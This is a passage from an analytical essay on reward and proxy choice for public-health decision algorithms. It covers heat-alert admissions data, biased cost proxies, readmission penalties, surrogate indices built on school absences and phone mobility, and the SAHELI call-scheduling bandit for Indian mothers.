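Evidence from New York City suggests the opposite. Until 2008 the city activated its heat emergency plan when forecasters expected a heat index of 105°F. It then lowered the threshold to 100°F, or 95°F on two days in a row, because local research had found that people were falling ill at lower temperatures. In *Quantifying the impact of changing the threshold*, Benmarhnia and colleagues (2019) counted Medicare admissions for heat stroke and related illness in the two summers before the change and the two summers after it.

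Admissions fell from 1.49 to 0.65 a day on days hot enough to meet the new trigger, and from 0.08 to 0.03 a day on other days. After matching and adjustment, the estimated effect was 0.80 fewer admissions per hot day (95% interval 0.27 to 1.33), or about 50 fewer over two summers. Benmarhnia and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false date for the change and, as expected, found no effect.

The estimate of 0.80 is probably too high. The hot days had an average heat index of about 112°F, so many of them would have activated the plan under the old rule too, and the new threshold cannot directly explain an improvement on those days. When the analysis covers only days below 105°F, where the rule did change, the reduction is 0.29 a day (0.06 to 0.52). The five summers from 2006 to 2010 also had only 158 such admissions, up to 20 of them on a single day, so one bad heat wave before 2008 could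 strongly influence the result.

Even the smaller figure is evidence against the idea that alerts always bring more heat patients into hospital. The most likely reason is that New York responds to an alert by opening air-conditioned cooling centres and sending teams out to homeless people, whereas in many other counties a Weather Service alert is mainly a message. If this help prevents enough illness, admissions can fall even though a larger share of ill people seek care.

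Results from other places are also mixed. *Evaluations of heat action plans for reducing the health impacts*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2021, reports fewer ambulance calls and emergency visits for heat conditions under Adelaide's plan but no reduction in emergency admissions under England's. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* (Rao, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results, and only seven of the 23 health studies it reviewed measured illness.

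A reward based on admission counts may favour alerts in a city with cooling centres and penalise them in a county without any, even if alerts do some good in both places. Considine and colleagues note that local responses to alerts vary widely, but their reward model has no variable for what a county does when an alert goes out. It can capture these differences only through each county's own records, which contain few alerts, and through features such as income and population density.

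### Leaving out the obvious heat diagnoses

Considine and colleagues left heat stroke and fluid disorders out of the reward because of care-seeking. They call the remaining hospitalisations "not-obviously-heat-related", reasoning that few people would connect, say, a urinary infection with the weather.

This remedy is sensible because the remaining conditions show no clear increase on alert days in the table, but it assumes that people seek care only for symptoms they can explain. A daughter who hears the alert and visits her father may find him confused from an infection and take him to hospital, although neither of them would have blamed the weather. The ratios close to 1.000 could mean that alerts have no effect on these illnesses, or that a small protective effect is offset by a small increase in care-seeking.

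The remedy removes heat stroke, the most direct harm from heat, from the reward. A hot day raises heat-stroke admissions by 45% and septicaemia admissions by 1.6%. Five diagnoses remain in the first version of the reward. In the Medicare study, septicaemia accounted for about 40% of admissions for those five, and two of the others, diabetes and peripheral vascular disease, showed no clear response to heat. An alert that cancelled the entire effect of a hot day would reduce total admissions for the five by only about 3%.

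That is another reason to doubt the size of the benefit in the heat-alert study, whose estimates imply that one alert prevents roughly 16% of a day's admissions in the 30 test counties. Some of the prevented admissions may fall on later days, but the intervals from the Medicare study rule out an average same-day reduction of more than about 3% for any of the five diagnoses.

One good argument for accepting the loss is that most deaths from heat do not look like heat deaths. New York City's *2024 NYC Heat-Related Mortality Report* (2024) estimates that hot weather kills about 580 residents each summer, only about seven of them directly through heat stress. In nearly all the other cases, heat makes an existing illness worse. A reward that counted only heat stroke would miss almost all of this harm, so the less obvious diagnoses belong in the count. An agency could track heat stroke separately,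 without having the algorithm optimise it, and investigate if it rises.

### People the inpatient records miss

Most people who fall ill from heat never become inpatients. According to *Heat Illness and Deaths*, by Wheeler, Lane and colleagues (2013), New York emergency departments treated and released an average of 447 heat patients a year between 2000 and 2011, while another 152 a year were hospitalised. A count of admissions therefore leaves out about three-quarters of the heat patients who reached a hospital. The count would also fall, which would look like an improvement, if doctors began sending home patients they used to admit, whatever happened to those patients afterwards.

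Admission counts also omit some of the worst cases. Wheeler and colleagues counted 13 heat stroke deaths a year. Where investigators recorded whether the person had cooling, they never found a working air conditioner in use. In New York City's 2021 report on heat deaths, the most common place to die from heat stress was a home without air conditioning. Someone who dies there before anyone calls an ambulance adds nothing to the admission count. The algorithm's reward for that day is therefore the same as if the person had stayed well, and higher than if a neighbour had found them in time for them to be admitted.

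The heat-alert reward also leaves out people under 65, but half of the patients with heat illness in the San Diego study were 61 or younger. That study excluded children because its hospitals saw too few of them to analyse.

These gaps affect the policy if the missing people need alerts on different days from the people in the data, as outdoor workers may.

The gaps also vary across social groups. New York City reports that Black residents die from heat stress at twice the rate of other residents, and attributes the difference to structural racism in housing, health care and other systems. People who struggle to reach or pay for a hospital can be sicker yet appear in its records less often, so a reward based on those records would direct help away from them.

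### When cost stood for need

American hospitals and insurers have already made this mistake on a large scale. Many of them used a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care to decide who should receive extra help with complex illnesses. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy for illness, since sick people generally cost more to treat. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested the algorithm at a large academic hospital.

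The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. They therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

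Researchers trained versions of a patient-selection algorithm on different targets. The version that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays selected more Black patients than the one that predicted total cost, though fewer than the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Hospital use was a better proxy for need than total spending but still had some of the same bias.

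The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new score reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%. New York State regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, about the findings in 2019. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. Encouragingly, the fix required only a different target, not a new kind of algorithm, and the hospital already had the data for it.

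### Penalties for readmission

In the other case, human managers responded to a financial reward. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals where unusually many patients return as inpatients within 30 days of going home. The penalty first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Congress wanted hospitals to prepare patients better for discharge. But a hospital can also reduce readmissions by turning away patients who need to come back, and a patient who dies at home in the second week does not count as a readmission.

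Readmissions fell under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, but whether deaths rose as a result has been disputed since 2018. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes in Heart Failure*, Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) followed 115,245 patients with heart failure. The share who returned within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% after the penalties began, while the share who died rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) analysed about eight million hospital stays and found that deaths after discharge had increased for heart failure and pneumonia but not for heart attack. The increase was concentrated among patients who had not been readmitted, as one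 would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) replied with a different analysis of Medicare data, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising before the programme existed, and saw no change in the trend when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties started. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare also found no evidence in 2018 that the programme had raised mortality. It noted that hospitals were admitting fewer mild cases over these years, so the remaining patients were sicker. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) had earlier found that the hospitals that reduced readmissions most tended to have slightly lower death rates.

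Nearly all general hospitals came under the penalties at the same time, so no good comparison group exists and the argument may never be settled. The evidence does not establish that the programme killed people, but it gives clearer grounds for doubting that health improved as much as readmissions fell. In 2019, Wadhera and colleagues counted every return to hospital within 30 days. Total returns had gone up because emergency departments were treating and releasing more patients, and hospitals were keeping more patients under observation, a status that can involve a night in a hospital bed without counting as an admission.

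Since October 2018, Medicare has calculated the penalties by comparing each hospital with others that treat a similar proportion of poor patients. It made this change after complaints that the original formula penalised hospitals for treating poor patients. Under a rule issued in 2025, the calculation also includes patients with private Medicare plans, starting with the 2027 fiscal year, but a patient who dies at home still does not count as a readmission.

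## The case for earlier signals: school absences and mobility data

Records of missed school days, or movement data from smartphones and watches, could cover some of the people whom hospital data leave out. Considine and colleagues suggested both in half a sentence in the first version of their paper. In the published version, they still want a system that accounts for the ways heat harms different groups and propose an algorithm with several objectives, but they drop both data sources without giving a reason. Conference papers are short, so the omission is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

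Other researchers have argued for such signals at greater length, mostly for influenza.

### What an earlier signal offers

The usual argument for using school absences and mobility data is speed. In *Electronic School Absenteeism Monitoring and Influenza Surveillance, Hong Kong*, Cheng, Cowling and colleagues (2012) pointed out that measures such as closing schools must come early in an epidemic to make much difference, but data from health services often arrive late. They looked at school absences, which can occur before a child receives treatment. A child with a fever misses school that morning, may see a doctor two days later, and will probably never need to be hospitalised.

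School absences also add children to the data, and phone records add working-age adults. School data are cheap too, because most of the 13,588 US school districts already collect absences daily in electronic systems, according to *The Oregon Child Absenteeism Due to Respiratory Disease Study (ORCHARDS)*.

Absences also have a statistical advantage because they are far more common than admissions. In the heat-alert study, a typical county had about one relevant admission a day for every 10,000 Medicare enrollees. Temte, Barlow and colleagues (2022), in *Cause-specific student absenteeism monitoring in K-12 schools*, followed a Wisconsin district with fewer than 4,000 pupils, where about 60 to 70 were off sick on an average school day in most years. Suppose an action changes either count by 5%. If the counts varied only by chance, an agency would need about 400 days of admissions data, but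 only about 7 days of absence data, for that change to equal the standard error of the average. Real absences vary much more than that because illness comes in waves. With the variation that Temte and colleagues recorded in 2018–19, the agency would need about 54 school days, which is still far fewer than for admissions.

Speed is a weaker reason than the other two for choosing a signal as a reward. The algorithms in the heat-alert study trained on summers that had ended years before, so a record that arrived after a year was as useful as one that arrived after a day. An agency needs fast data when it is responding to an outbreak in progress, or when its algorithm keeps learning after deployment.

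The case for using school absences also depends on what they represent. A child who misses school with heat exhaustion has been harmed, and an agency might reasonably count that harm for its own sake. Considine and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, since they proposed the new measures as additions to the hospital data. Absences are harder to justify as a proxy for something more serious that comes later, such as admissions.

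### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

A surrogate is a proxy that researchers measure earlier than the outcome and use to infer an action's effect on that outcome. Cancer trials often use tumour size in this way because survival takes years to observe. In 1989 Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write roughly as follows:

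Y ⊥ W | S, X

Y is the outcome, W records whether the action took place, S is the surrogate, and X is the set of background characteristics that the action cannot affect. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once we know". The condition therefore means that once we know the surrogate and the background characteristics, knowing whether the action took place doesn't help us predict the outcome. If absences were a valid surrogate for admissions, two otherwise similar days with 200 absences each would have the same expected number of admissions, even if the agency had acted on only one of those days.

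Here is an invented case that fails the test. In a county's records, hospital admissions fall by one for every 100 fewer school absences. During a hot September, the county moves its few mobile cooling units from day centres for older people to schools. Absences fall by 100, but three more older people go into hospital because their day centres are no longer cooled.

- Change predicted from absences: −100 × 0.01 = −1 admission
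- Direct effect, which does not pass through absences: +3 admissions
- Actual change: −1 + 3 = +2 admissions

The prediction has the wrong sign. An algorithm rewarded for reducing absences would score the move as a success and repeat it on the next hot day. The figure of one admission per 100 absences may be a good estimate of what happens when children stay well, but it leaves out everything the action does to people who are not at school. In this case, any direct harm larger than one admission turns the predicted benefit into a net harm.

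Statisticians call it the "surrogate paradox" when an action improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though the two normally improve together. This can occur even when the action has no direct effect on the outcome. Surrogacy also fails if an unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

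Influenza is an unmeasured factor that raises both absences and admissions. Suppose the agency tells parents that a child with a mild cough may attend school. Absences fall, but influenza in the town does not, and it may rise once the coughing children are back in class. If 200 children are absent on one day before the message and 200 on another day after it, influenza is probably more widespread on the later day, because more children had to be ill for 200 to stay at home. Admissions will therefore be higher on that day than predicted from the records. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for unmeasured factors of this kind, but such corrections rely on further assumptions.

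### Combining several signals into an index

Athey and colleagues reduce the problem by using several surrogates at once. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records the action and the surrogates, but not the outcome. The other is observational and records the surrogates and the outcome, but not the action. From the observational data the researcher estimates the surrogate index, which is the expected outcome for each combination of surrogates and background characteristics:

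μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

The researcher then calculates this index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average with and without the action. In the simplest, linear version, the researcher multiplies the action's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adds the results. Suppose an action lowers absences by 50 and ambulance calls by 4, and the weights estimated from past records are 0.01 admissions per absence and 0.2 per call. The predicted reduction is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 admissions.

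The comparison gives the true effect on the outcome under three assumptions.

- **Unconfoundedness.** After adjustment for the background characteristics, the cases with the action and the cases without it must be alike. A randomised experiment guarantees this. Ordinary heat-alert records do not, because forecasters issue alerts on the most dangerous days.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the surrogates together.
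- **Comparability.** The surrogates must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. A weight estimated from winter influenza, for example, must also hold during a July heat wave if the agency wants to use it there.

Extra surrogates can make the second assumption more believable by covering more of the routes from action to outcome. In the cooling-unit example, attendance at the day centres might have revealed the problem. But Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in these two sets of data, so an assumption can fail badly without any sign in the data. To check the assumptions, a researcher needs records that contain the action, the surrogates and the outcome together.

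Athey and colleagues had such records for a job-training experiment in California, and they hid part of them to test whether the method could recover the long-term effect. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and the information about who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Their estimate, using outcomes from the first six quarters, came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those from using the actual long-term results, because the index discards variation in later employment that is unrelated to the surrogates.

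Smaller errors would be very useful in the heat-alert problem, where the effect of an alert is so faint, but the employment result does not transfer easily. Employment in the first 18 months is an early measurement of nearly the same thing as employment over nine years, in the same people. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, uses "autosurrogate" for the simplest case, in which the early effect on a measure stands in for the later effect on that measure. Pupils' absences and pensioners' hospital admissions are different quantities in different people, and the causal path between them is much less obvious.

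A surrogate that works for one action can also fail for another. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well if all its past advertisements were informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An algorithm that tries many advertisements and keeps whichever gets the most clicks will tend to select clickbait. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. A health agency would need separate entries in that library for heat alerts, school closures and vaccination campaigns.

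### School absences as a signal of influenza

The Wisconsin study is a good test of what absences can reveal because Temte and colleagues separated absences by cause. When parents telephoned to report an absence, a recorded message prompted them to mention symptoms such as fever and cough, and school staff then chose a reason from a list. The researchers compared these records with laboratory-confirmed influenza at five local clinics over six winters.

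Absences for flu-like illness had a correlation of 0.57 with the clinic cases and ran one day ahead of them. Absences for any illness had a correlation of 0.49 and ran ten days ahead. Absences for all reasons had a correlation of 0.27 and ran six days behind, so they give no early warning.

A ten-day lead would help a hospital plan staff rotas. But Temte and colleagues found each lead time by shifting the two series against each other and keeping the shift with the highest correlation, so a forecaster working in real time might not do as well. Other winter infections that peak before influenza may also account for part of the ten days. Even the flu-like absences explain only about a third of the variation in clinic cases.

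Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *School-based surveillance of acute infectious disease in children*, a systematic review, found that total absences mostly peaked after other surveillance systems had already detected influenza. Absences for illness peaked between four weeks before and eleven weeks after the other systems. Absences for specific symptoms did best, peaking at the same time as the other systems or one to two weeks earlier. All fifteen papers in the review dealt with influenza, so they do not directly support using absences for heat.

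*Predicting virologically confirmed influenza using school absences in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania* describes similar disagreement among earlier studies. Absences for flu-like illness predicted outbreaks well in Japan, but in Hong Kong they often rose when influenza was not the cause. Total absences predicted outbreaks poorly in New York City.

The most impressive result is from the 2009 influenza pandemic, when absences for flu-like illness in one area correlated at 0.92 with weekly hospital cases. Temte and colleagues warn against expecting such a close match in an ordinary winter, because the pandemic's autumn wave was strong enough to show clearly in both series.

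Most absences are not caused by infection. In the Wisconsin district, illness accounted for 19% of them and flu-like illness for 2%. The rest include appointments, family trips and truancy. Total absence rose with age while flu-like absence fell, so a policy could lower total absences considerably by improving the attendance of healthy teenagers.

School holidays also leave gaps in the absence data. The Wisconsin schools were open for about 175 days a year, less than half the year. *Evaluation of school absenteeism data for early outbreak detection, New York City* found that the winter break probably slowed the spread of influenza in schools and made the signals harder to interpret.

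The gap in absence data is much worse for heat alerts. In the counties that Considine and colleagues used to fit their reward model, half of all alerts fell between about 8 July and 7 August, when most American schools are closed. A reward based on absences would be missing for most of the decisions that matter. The algorithm would have to learn from data from May, early June and September, when alerts may work differently.

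### Good timing, misleading totals

An early-warning system has to show when influenza is rising. A reward also needs a meaningful season total, because the algorithm adds it up over the whole season and chooses the policy with the better total. The Wisconsin data allow a simple check of whether absence totals meet this requirement. The table uses figures from Temte and colleagues, excluding the last school year, which ended early. The absence columns give the share of all possible pupil-days that were missed.

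| School year | Influenza season | Confirmed clinic cases | Flu-like absence | Any illness | All absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Moderately severe | 248 | 0.21% | 1.91% | 8.98% |
| 2015–16 | Low | 125 | 0.25% | 1.91% | 8.80% |
| 2016–17 | Moderate | 141 | 0.20% | 1.83% | 8.70% |
| 2017–18 | Severe | 332 | 0.19% | 1.74% | 9.42% |
| 2018–19 | Moderate | 149 | 0.17% | 1.53% | 10.26% |

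The mildest season, 2015–16, had the most flu-like absence, and the most severe, 2017–18, had nearly the least. A reward that penalised flu-like absences would therefore rank 2017–18 as the healthier year, although the clinics confirmed more than twice as many cases that season. The clinics also tested more patients in 2017–18, but the share who tested positive was higher too, at 32% compared with 18% in 2015–16.

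Five seasons in one district show that a series can follow influenza fairly well from week to week and still rank whole years in the wrong order, though they are too few to establish a general rule. Other viruses also cause fever and coughs, and only 30% of the children with respiratory infections whom the researchers visited at home had influenza. Parents and school staff may also change how they report these symptoms.

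The baseline also drifts. Between 2016–17 and 2018–19, two seasons of similar severity, total absence rose by nearly a fifth while absence for illness fell by a sixth. An agency that had rewarded lower total absence would have concluded that health was getting worse. The pandemic may have shifted the baseline again. Parents may now be quicker to keep a coughing child at home, and a school may record a pupil who joins lessons online as present. If so, the number of admissions per 100 absences has changed since 2019, and an index fitted to older records violates the comparability assumption.

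### Actions that change the attendance record

The problems described so far come from the signal itself. Others arise when an algorithm chooses actions that affect who attends school.

Suppose an agency issues a heat alert on a school day in September, and the parents of 50 healthy children decide to keep them at home. The alert has protected those children, but the register shows 50 more absences, just as it would if they had fallen ill. A reward that penalises absences would teach the algorithm not to issue the alert. The care-seeking effect in hospital data is similar, but absences are probably more vulnerable to this problem because keeping a child at home is far easier than getting someone admitted to hospital.

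Messages can also distort the causes that parents report. The Wisconsin flu-like category depends on what parents mention by phone, so a campaign that taught them the symptoms of influenza would probably raise the count even if no more children were ill. A shorter recorded message would probably lower it.

School closure is the extreme case because a closed school records no absences. An average of 397 pupils were absent from the Wisconsin district each day in 2018–19, and closing the schools would cut recorded absences to zero overnight. At the invented rate of one admission per 100 absences, a surrogate index would count the closure as preventing about four admissions a day, whether or not any infection was spreading. An algorithm able to close schools would quickly learn that closing them improves the index.

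The designer could leave closed days out of the total. But a district that closed its schools at the height of an outbreak would then avoid its worst scores, so closure would still look attractive. The designer could also estimate how many pupils would have been absent if the schools had stayed open. That estimate has to come from a model, which would have the least data in the situations where the agency most needed the estimate. The Wisconsin records, for example, stop after 13 March 2020, when the schools closed because of COVID-19.

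### Movement recorded by phones and watches

Phone data avoid the problem of school holidays and include adults of working age. Location records can show how many phones left home on a given day and how far they travelled. In an epidemic, movement plausibly affects illness because people have to meet to infect one another, and they meet days before any resulting hospital admission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers and governments used such data to judge whether people were staying at home.

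The effect of movement on infections depends on what people do when they meet. In spring 2020 people travelled less, but also kept their distance and cancelled gatherings. A model fitted to those weeks could easily attribute the effect of all these precautions to the fall in movement. Later, shoppers might wear masks and already be immune, and shops might keep their doors open. The same number of trips would then lead to fewer infections. This is another failure of comparability, and it would affect any index whose weights came from the first wave.

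Phone datasets also leave out people who have no smartphone or refuse to share their location. If these people are disproportionately older or from particular racial groups, a reward based on the data gives those groups too little weight. This would be a serious fault for decisions about heat, because the risk of dying from heat varies with both age and race. A larger sample would not fix the problem if it left out the same people.

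Heat raises a more basic problem, because it is unclear whether less movement is good or bad. During a heat wave, a phone may stay in one flat all afternoon because its owner has air conditioning and no reason to go out, because she cancelled a walk after the alert, or because she is stuck on the top floor at 95°F, unable to manage the stairs. The location record is identical in all three cases, but in the last she is in danger.

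A reward for less movement would therefore count the most dangerous case as a success. It would also penalise the alert for every person who travelled to a cooling centre, which is one of the alert's aims. Rewarding more movement would be no better, since it would favour days when people worked and exercised in the sun. Data on destinations could distinguish trips to a library from trips to a building site, but they would not show the temperature inside a flat.

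In an epidemic, the government can also directly change how much people move. A strict stay-at-home order reduces movement whether the virus is common or almost absent. An algorithm rewarded only for reducing movement would always prefer the strictest order available, regardless of the number of infections.

### Using a signal as input, predictor or reward

An agency can use the same attendance figures in three different ways, and each needs its own evidence.

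| Use of absences | What the agency does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adds absences to the state, so that the policy can respond to them | Absences carry information about current or coming illness that the agency does not already have |
| Predictor | Estimates an action's effect on admissions from its effect on absences | The surrogate-index assumptions hold for that action |
| Reward | Trains the algorithm to make absences as low as possible | The policy with the fewest absences is also the best one for health, out of all the policies the algorithm can try |

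Nearly all the research on absences and influenza concerns the first use. *Estimating the Effectiveness of Early Control Measures through School Absenteeism Surveillance* describes a monitoring system in 17 primary schools in the Chinese province of Hubei. Between April 2012 and January 2014 the system produced 52 signals, and investigators confirmed three outbreaks. Compared with traditional surveillance, the signal came three days earlier for mumps and two to four days earlier for flu-like illness, but no earlier for chickenpox. Using an epidemic model, the researchers estimated that acting on the early signal gave additional protection against mumps but not against chickenpox.

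Most of the 52 signals were probably false alarms. An agency can tolerate false alarms in an input, because someone investigates, finds nothing and goes back to other work. An algorithm can also learn how much weight to give a rise in absences, because it isn't rewarded for reducing them. If the state includes recent alerts, it can even learn that absences mean less on the day after an alert. If the signals were used in the reward instead, the same false alarms would count as harm, and the algorithm would change its policy to avoid them.

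For the same reason, the correlation of 0.57 in Wisconsin supports using school absences as an input rather than as the reward. It comes from years when nobody was choosing health measures to lower absences, so it cannot show what would happen to influenza if an algorithm did. The obvious ways to lower absences include closing schools and persuading sick children to attend.

Evidence for the second use is strongest outside public health. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index in a business where the outcome of interest was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index gave estimates of the treatment's effect indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy trained on the index detectably outperformed existing practice, but a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not. Early revenue evidently contained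 useful information, but maximising it directly was not a good way to use that information.

This result suggests that an agency that must learn from early signals should reward the predicted outcome rather than the raw signal. Companies already do something similar. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an "overall evaluation criterion", a single measure, often built from surrogates, that a company uses to decide whether a change has succeeded. But a company typically applies the criterion to a limited number of changes that its own staff designed. A reinforcement-learning algorithm may try thousands of policies and keep the one with the highest score, which makes it much more likely to find an action for which the prediction is wrong.

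For heat alerts, the state could reasonably include school absences in May, early June and September, alongside the weather and the alert history. If the agency also wants the reward to include children, counting pupils whom a school nurse treats for heat illness would be better than counting absences. An alert might still make staff quicker to recognise the symptoms, but the count would not include healthy children who stayed at home.

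## Rewarding participation: maternal health calls

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN tracks each week whether mothers listen to its recorded health advice. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly automated voice message of a minute or two until the baby is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone a woman to encourage her to keep listening or to sort out a practical problem, but they can reach only a few hundred women a week out of many thousands.

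From April 2022, an algorithm called SAHELI selected which mothers to call. According to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, the project served more than 350,000 mothers before it ended in the summer of 2025. Unlike the heat-alert policies, which have run only in a simulator, SAHELI was used with real people.

The algorithm earns a reward of 1 for each week in which a woman hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and 0 for any other week. This reward is easy to measure because the telephone system automatically records every woman's listening each week. Health data would take months to arrive and would have many gaps. When ARMMAN's staff later tried to survey 3,024 mothers by telephone, they completed interviews with only about half.

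### Choosing whom to call

SAHELI models the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can play only a few at a time. The machines are restless because they change even when nobody plays them. Here each machine represents a mother, and a play is a live call. Each week she is either engaged or not, and her state the next week depends on her current state and whether someone calls her.

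In this example with invented probabilities, two mothers are currently not engaged, and the health worker has time for one call. We assume that calling a mother who is already engaged makes no difference.

| Chance of being engaged next week | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Not engaged now, no call (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Not engaged now, call (c) | 80% | 30% |
| Engaged now (q) | 50% | 90% |

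A call raises A's chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points and B's by only 20, so a planner looking one week ahead would call A. But A starts and stops listening whatever anyone does, and the effect of the call is gone a week later. B tends to stay as she is, so if the call gets her listening, she will probably keep listening for a long time.

To put a number on this, let D be the total number of extra engaged weeks that follow from a mother being engaged now rather than not. She gains this week, and she carries part of the advantage into the next:

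D = 1 + (q − p)D, so D = 1 / (1 − q + p)

D is 1 week for A and 5 weeks for B. A call is worth (c − p) × D, which is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 weeks for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1 week for B, so the health worker should call B.

In this example those two values are also the mothers' Whittle indices, named after the mathematician who proposed the method in 1988. Suppose the planner received a bonus for not calling a mother that week. Her index is the smallest bonus that would make calling and not calling equally good. The bonus is imaginary and is used only to rank the mothers. Each week the algorithm computes every mother's index separately and sends the health workers the names of those with the highest indices. Finding the exact best policy would mean considering every combination of engaged and disengaged mothers, which is infeasible with thousands of them, so the algorithm uses the index as a practical approximation.

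Mothers like B are common. In the first trial of the method (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*), 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of starting again on their own after they stopped listening. In simulations that mixed such women with others who return on their own, ranking women by next week's gain could do worse than choosing them at random.

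The probabilities are the weak point, because no woman receives enough calls for researchers to estimate hers directly. Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled each cluster's data. They then assigned each new mother to a cluster using details she gave ARMMAN at registration, such as her age, education and income.

### What the calls did to listening

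The trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women and ran for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues divided them at random into three groups of about 7,670. In one group, the algorithm chose about 225 women a week for a call. In another, staff made the same number of calls in order of enrolment, a method that non-profits often use. Women in the last group received calls from ARMMAN only if they asked for them.

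Listening fell in all three groups. Mate and colleagues counted each week of listening that a woman lost, relative to the start, as one "engagement drop". The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The algorithm's calls prevented 622 of these, or 32% (p = 0.044). Calls in order of enrolment seem to have achieved very little, preventing 101, or 5% (p = 0.74).

The 32% reduction is a share of the decline in listening, not of all listening, so it sounds larger than it is. Spread over the whole group, the 622 extra weeks of engagement raise the proportion of women engaged in an average week by about 1.2 percentage points. Each call added roughly 0.4 weeks of engagement within the trial, compared with 0.06 for calls made in order of enrolment. That is still a good gain from a better call list for a charity that has to make the calls anyway.

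The evidence that the algorithm beat the enrolment list is weaker than the evidence that it beat making no calls. Mate and colleagues describe the difference between the algorithm and the list as significant, but its p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial also does not show how much of the gain required a bandit model. In the first week, the algorithm made all its calls to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of calls under the enrolment list. No group in the trial tested a rule of calling only women who had stopped listening, which would have needed no model of the future.

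*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two follow-up trials, with 44,000 women in January 2022 and 15,000 in May 2022, in which the algorithm's gains were not significant. The predicted probabilities were more accurate in May 2022 than in the successful 2021 trial, yet the policy did worse.

That result makes sense because a small error about a mother near the cut-off can change who receives a call, while an error about one who would rank 5,000th under any estimate does no harm. ARMMAN's research partners therefore began training the prediction model to maximise the estimated listening that its choice of calls would produce, rather than the average accuracy of its probabilities. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that in a trial of 9,000 women, the new version prevented 31% of engagement drops and the old one 10%.

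The new training method makes the algorithm better at raising listening. It cannot make listening a better measure of health.

### Did listening change health?

Getting mothers to listen more improves health only if the extra advice changes what they do and those changes make them or their babies healthier. The 2021 trial collected no health data. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, made a first attempt to measure effects beyond listening. Among women who later answered a survey, a live call raised listening by 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages, or about a minute and a half in total. For the main survey comparison, they kept only the called women whose listening had risen relative to others, and matched each with a woman from the control group. That choice favours the calls, because women who start listening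 more may also be more motivated in other ways. Even so, overall survey scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.13).

A later and larger study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), randomly divided 34,453 women into a group eligible for calls and a control group. The researchers also ran the algorithm on the control group to find out whom it would have chosen, so that they could compare similar women in the two groups. After the births, interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to asked about her health and her baby's. The table gives some of the answers for the first two of the study's three cohorts.

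| Survey question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium pills since the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron pills since the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's birth weight given as 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Can name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.47 |
| Took the recommended iron during pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.78 |
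| Has heard the messages regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.66 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present the first three rows as significant improvements in behaviour and knowledge. If the calls caused the difference in calcium use, one extra mother took the pills for about every 16 who answered a call, which would be a good result for a short conversation. There are several reasons to be cautious about this result.

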